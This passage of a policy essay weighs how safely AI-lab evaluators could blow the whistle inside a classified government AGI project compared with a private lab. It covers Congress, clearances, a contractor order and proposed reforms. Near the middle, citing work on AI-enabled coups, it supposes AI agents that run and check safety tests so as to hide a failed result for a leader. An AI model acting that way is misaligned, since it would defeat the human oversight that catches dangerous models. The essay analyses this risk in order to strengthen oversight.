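Congress is the strongest reason to think staff could warn more safely inside a government project. A committee can question the project's leaders in a closed hearing, and Congress can cut off the project's funding. No official who receives a report under SB 53 has comparable power over a private lab. Members of Congress also don't depend on the project's leaders for their jobs.

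A secret hearing puts limited pressure on anyone, though, because members can't easily tell the public what they learned. If the President's party controls both chambers, its members may not want to embarrass him. This will matter less in the House from January 2027, when Democrats take control. But the evaluator can't plan around elections, and her model could be in use for two years before the next election.

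### Why it might be more dangerous

The evaluator could go to prison for telling the public something that would previously have got her fired or sued. She would generally avoid prosecution if she used only authorised channels and handled her documents properly. But people tend to go outside their organisation when their managers ignore them, and most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied eventually did. Going to an inspector general counts as going outside, so many of them might have had a lawful route in a classified project. The criminal penalties would matter most to those whose inspector general did nothing.

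The government could take away a whistleblower's clearance, and no court could examine whether it had a good reason. A manager at a private lab can similarly cut off an employee's access to a model without a hearing. But that employee's next employer might not know or care, whereas other agencies would see that the government whistleblower had lost her clearance.

If one government project employed everyone who worked on the most advanced AI, a whistleblower who left would have no comparable employer to move to. Todor Markov, by contrast, was able to leave OpenAI for Anthropic and then give evidence against his former chief executive. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect whistleblowers' relatives, although spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. If both spouses worked on the project, one report could endanger both incomes.

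A national project might still include several companies, as Aschenbrenner expected, so a staff member could change employers without leaving it. But she would need the same government's permission to work at each company, and companies that depend on one customer may not hire someone that customer dislikes. The Defense Department left Anthropic out of its May agreements after a dispute over limits on how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic can still sell to other customers and employ people who agree with it. A company that worked only for a government project would find it much harder to refuse the government's demands.

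The executive branch would also control many of the channels staff could use to give warnings. On November 20, 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information, and to follow its instructions about what to withhold. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) reports that a company that disobeys could lose its contracts or be barred from new ones.

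If the evaluator tells a committee about the failed test and the committee asks the lab for her report, the order requires the lab to alert the White House, which can tell the lab to withhold it. The President's staff may then be able to guess who spoke. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the order is "clearly unconstitutional". She also pointed out that whistleblower law protects people who disclose misconduct to Congress, but not a company that loses a contract for answering a congressional request.

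The contractors bill might partly change that. Both the Senate's May text and the House's July text treat the contractor itself as a "protected individual". A lab that gave Congress evidence of a substantial and specific danger could argue that cancelling its contract was a reprisal. Its argument would be weaker if it had only handed over whatever the committee asked for, because the bill protects disclosing evidence of wrongdoing or danger rather than cooperation in general.

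Many Democrats opposed an anti-fraud bill in June because they feared it would give the administration more political influence over inspectors general, another channel for staff warnings (Newhouse 2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*). The administration has also been considering greatly expanding agencies' use of non-disclosure agreements (Wagner 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

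Private labs also control their own internal channels, but an evaluator at one can go past her employer to officials who don't work for it. The November order applies to companies' answers to Congress, so it doesn't cancel an employee's right to make a protected disclosure herself. In a government project, most of the officials who could see an evaluator's evidence would answer to the same President as her managers. If he had approved the model himself, only Congress would be clearly independent of him.

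### Fewer people who could speak

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society, has examined whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively conclude that a single project would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. They find the effect on security less clear, because a single project could have better defences but would also attract more determined spies.

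When several labs compete, staff at one can compare its safety tests with those of its rivals, and rivals can expose false claims. If a single government project decides that a failed test is acceptable, its evaluators have no outside standard to cite. Bommasani and colleagues name whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the main ways to make AI development more transparent. A classified project would publish little and restrict outside testing, so it would depend more on its own staff to report dangers.

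A government AI project might not have many staff who could warn anyone. Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. AI systems that replace those people could remove this check. The paper is about coups, but the same reasoning applies to a leader who wants to hide a dangerous test result. AI agents that do what the leader wants might run and check the tests, and secrecy rules would keep other employees from seeing the result.

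A report becomes more likely as more people see the result. If n people see it and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

- With 200 people, the chance is about 98 percent.
- With 20 people, it is about 33 percent.

To get back to 98 percent with 20 people, each would need about an 18 percent chance of reporting, nine times the original figure. People don't decide independently, since a frightened team may stay silent together. But the calculation suggests that a project that limits a secret to a tenth as many people needs much stronger protection for each of them.

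Aschenbrenner would probably accept limiting the project to a small circle of people to keep spies out. His case for a government project also relies on American checks and balances, which he trusts more than the promises of a lab's chief executive. That preference is reasonable, and his own dismissal gave him little reason to trust a company's internal channels. But those checks work only if someone tells Congress or the courts what is happening. A government project that guarded its secrets well but gave its staff little protection would weaken them.

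### Reforms that would change the comparison

Most of the advantages of a government project come from laws that Congress could extend to private labs. Several of the dangers come from secrecy and central control, which would be part of any classified project. Reform could greatly reduce those dangers but not remove them.

The easiest step would be to keep the Senate's repeal of the intelligence exclusions in the contractors bill. A contractor's engineer could then get a jury trial over a dismissal even if she found the danger in intelligence work. She would also need a way to win compensation in court if an agency revoked her clearance in retaliation, because the company could truthfully say it dismissed her for lacking a clearance.

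If Congress set up a national AI project, it could also write protections into the law that created it:

- Put the project outside the intelligence community, and stop the President from excluding its staff from the Whistleblower Protection Act.
- Give the project its own inspector general, with staff who can rerun a model's safety tests, and allow dismissal only for a serious reason. The Supreme Court might not accept that limit on the President's power.
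- Let staff take classified warnings directly to named members of both parties on the relevant committees. If officials hadn't given security directions within seven days, standard ones would apply automatically.
- Require a decision within 30 days when a former employee submits writing about safety for review, with a quick appeal to a judge.

The seven-day rule would be cheap, and it would prevent delays like the one that held up the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard.

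Congress could also create more rules for staff to enforce. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would apply to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to Vincent, the companies would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours, and dangerous weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

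If the lab hid the failed test from the Defense Department, the evaluator could then report a broken rule as well as a danger, and section 4701 would protect her unless the intelligence exclusion applied. But the bill is mainly aimed at insiders who steal or sabotage models. A company anxious to catch them might watch all its staff more closely, and could suspect theft when an employee was gathering evidence for an inspector general. The Defense Department could reduce that risk by requiring companies to treat contact with an authorised channel as lawful unless they have separate evidence of theft.

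Wagner describes a bill from Virginia Democrats that would let federal whistleblowers sue if their agency disciplined them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. It would be most useful if the administration does expand those agreements, because without the bill an agency could use them to punish an employee for revealing something that was never classified.

Congress could also protect outside warnings by paying at least two independent testing groups to employ cleared staff and examine the project's models. Each group would report to the project and to the congressional committees at the same time. An evaluator inside the project could then compare her results with theirs, and her managers couldn't hide the danger by firing her.
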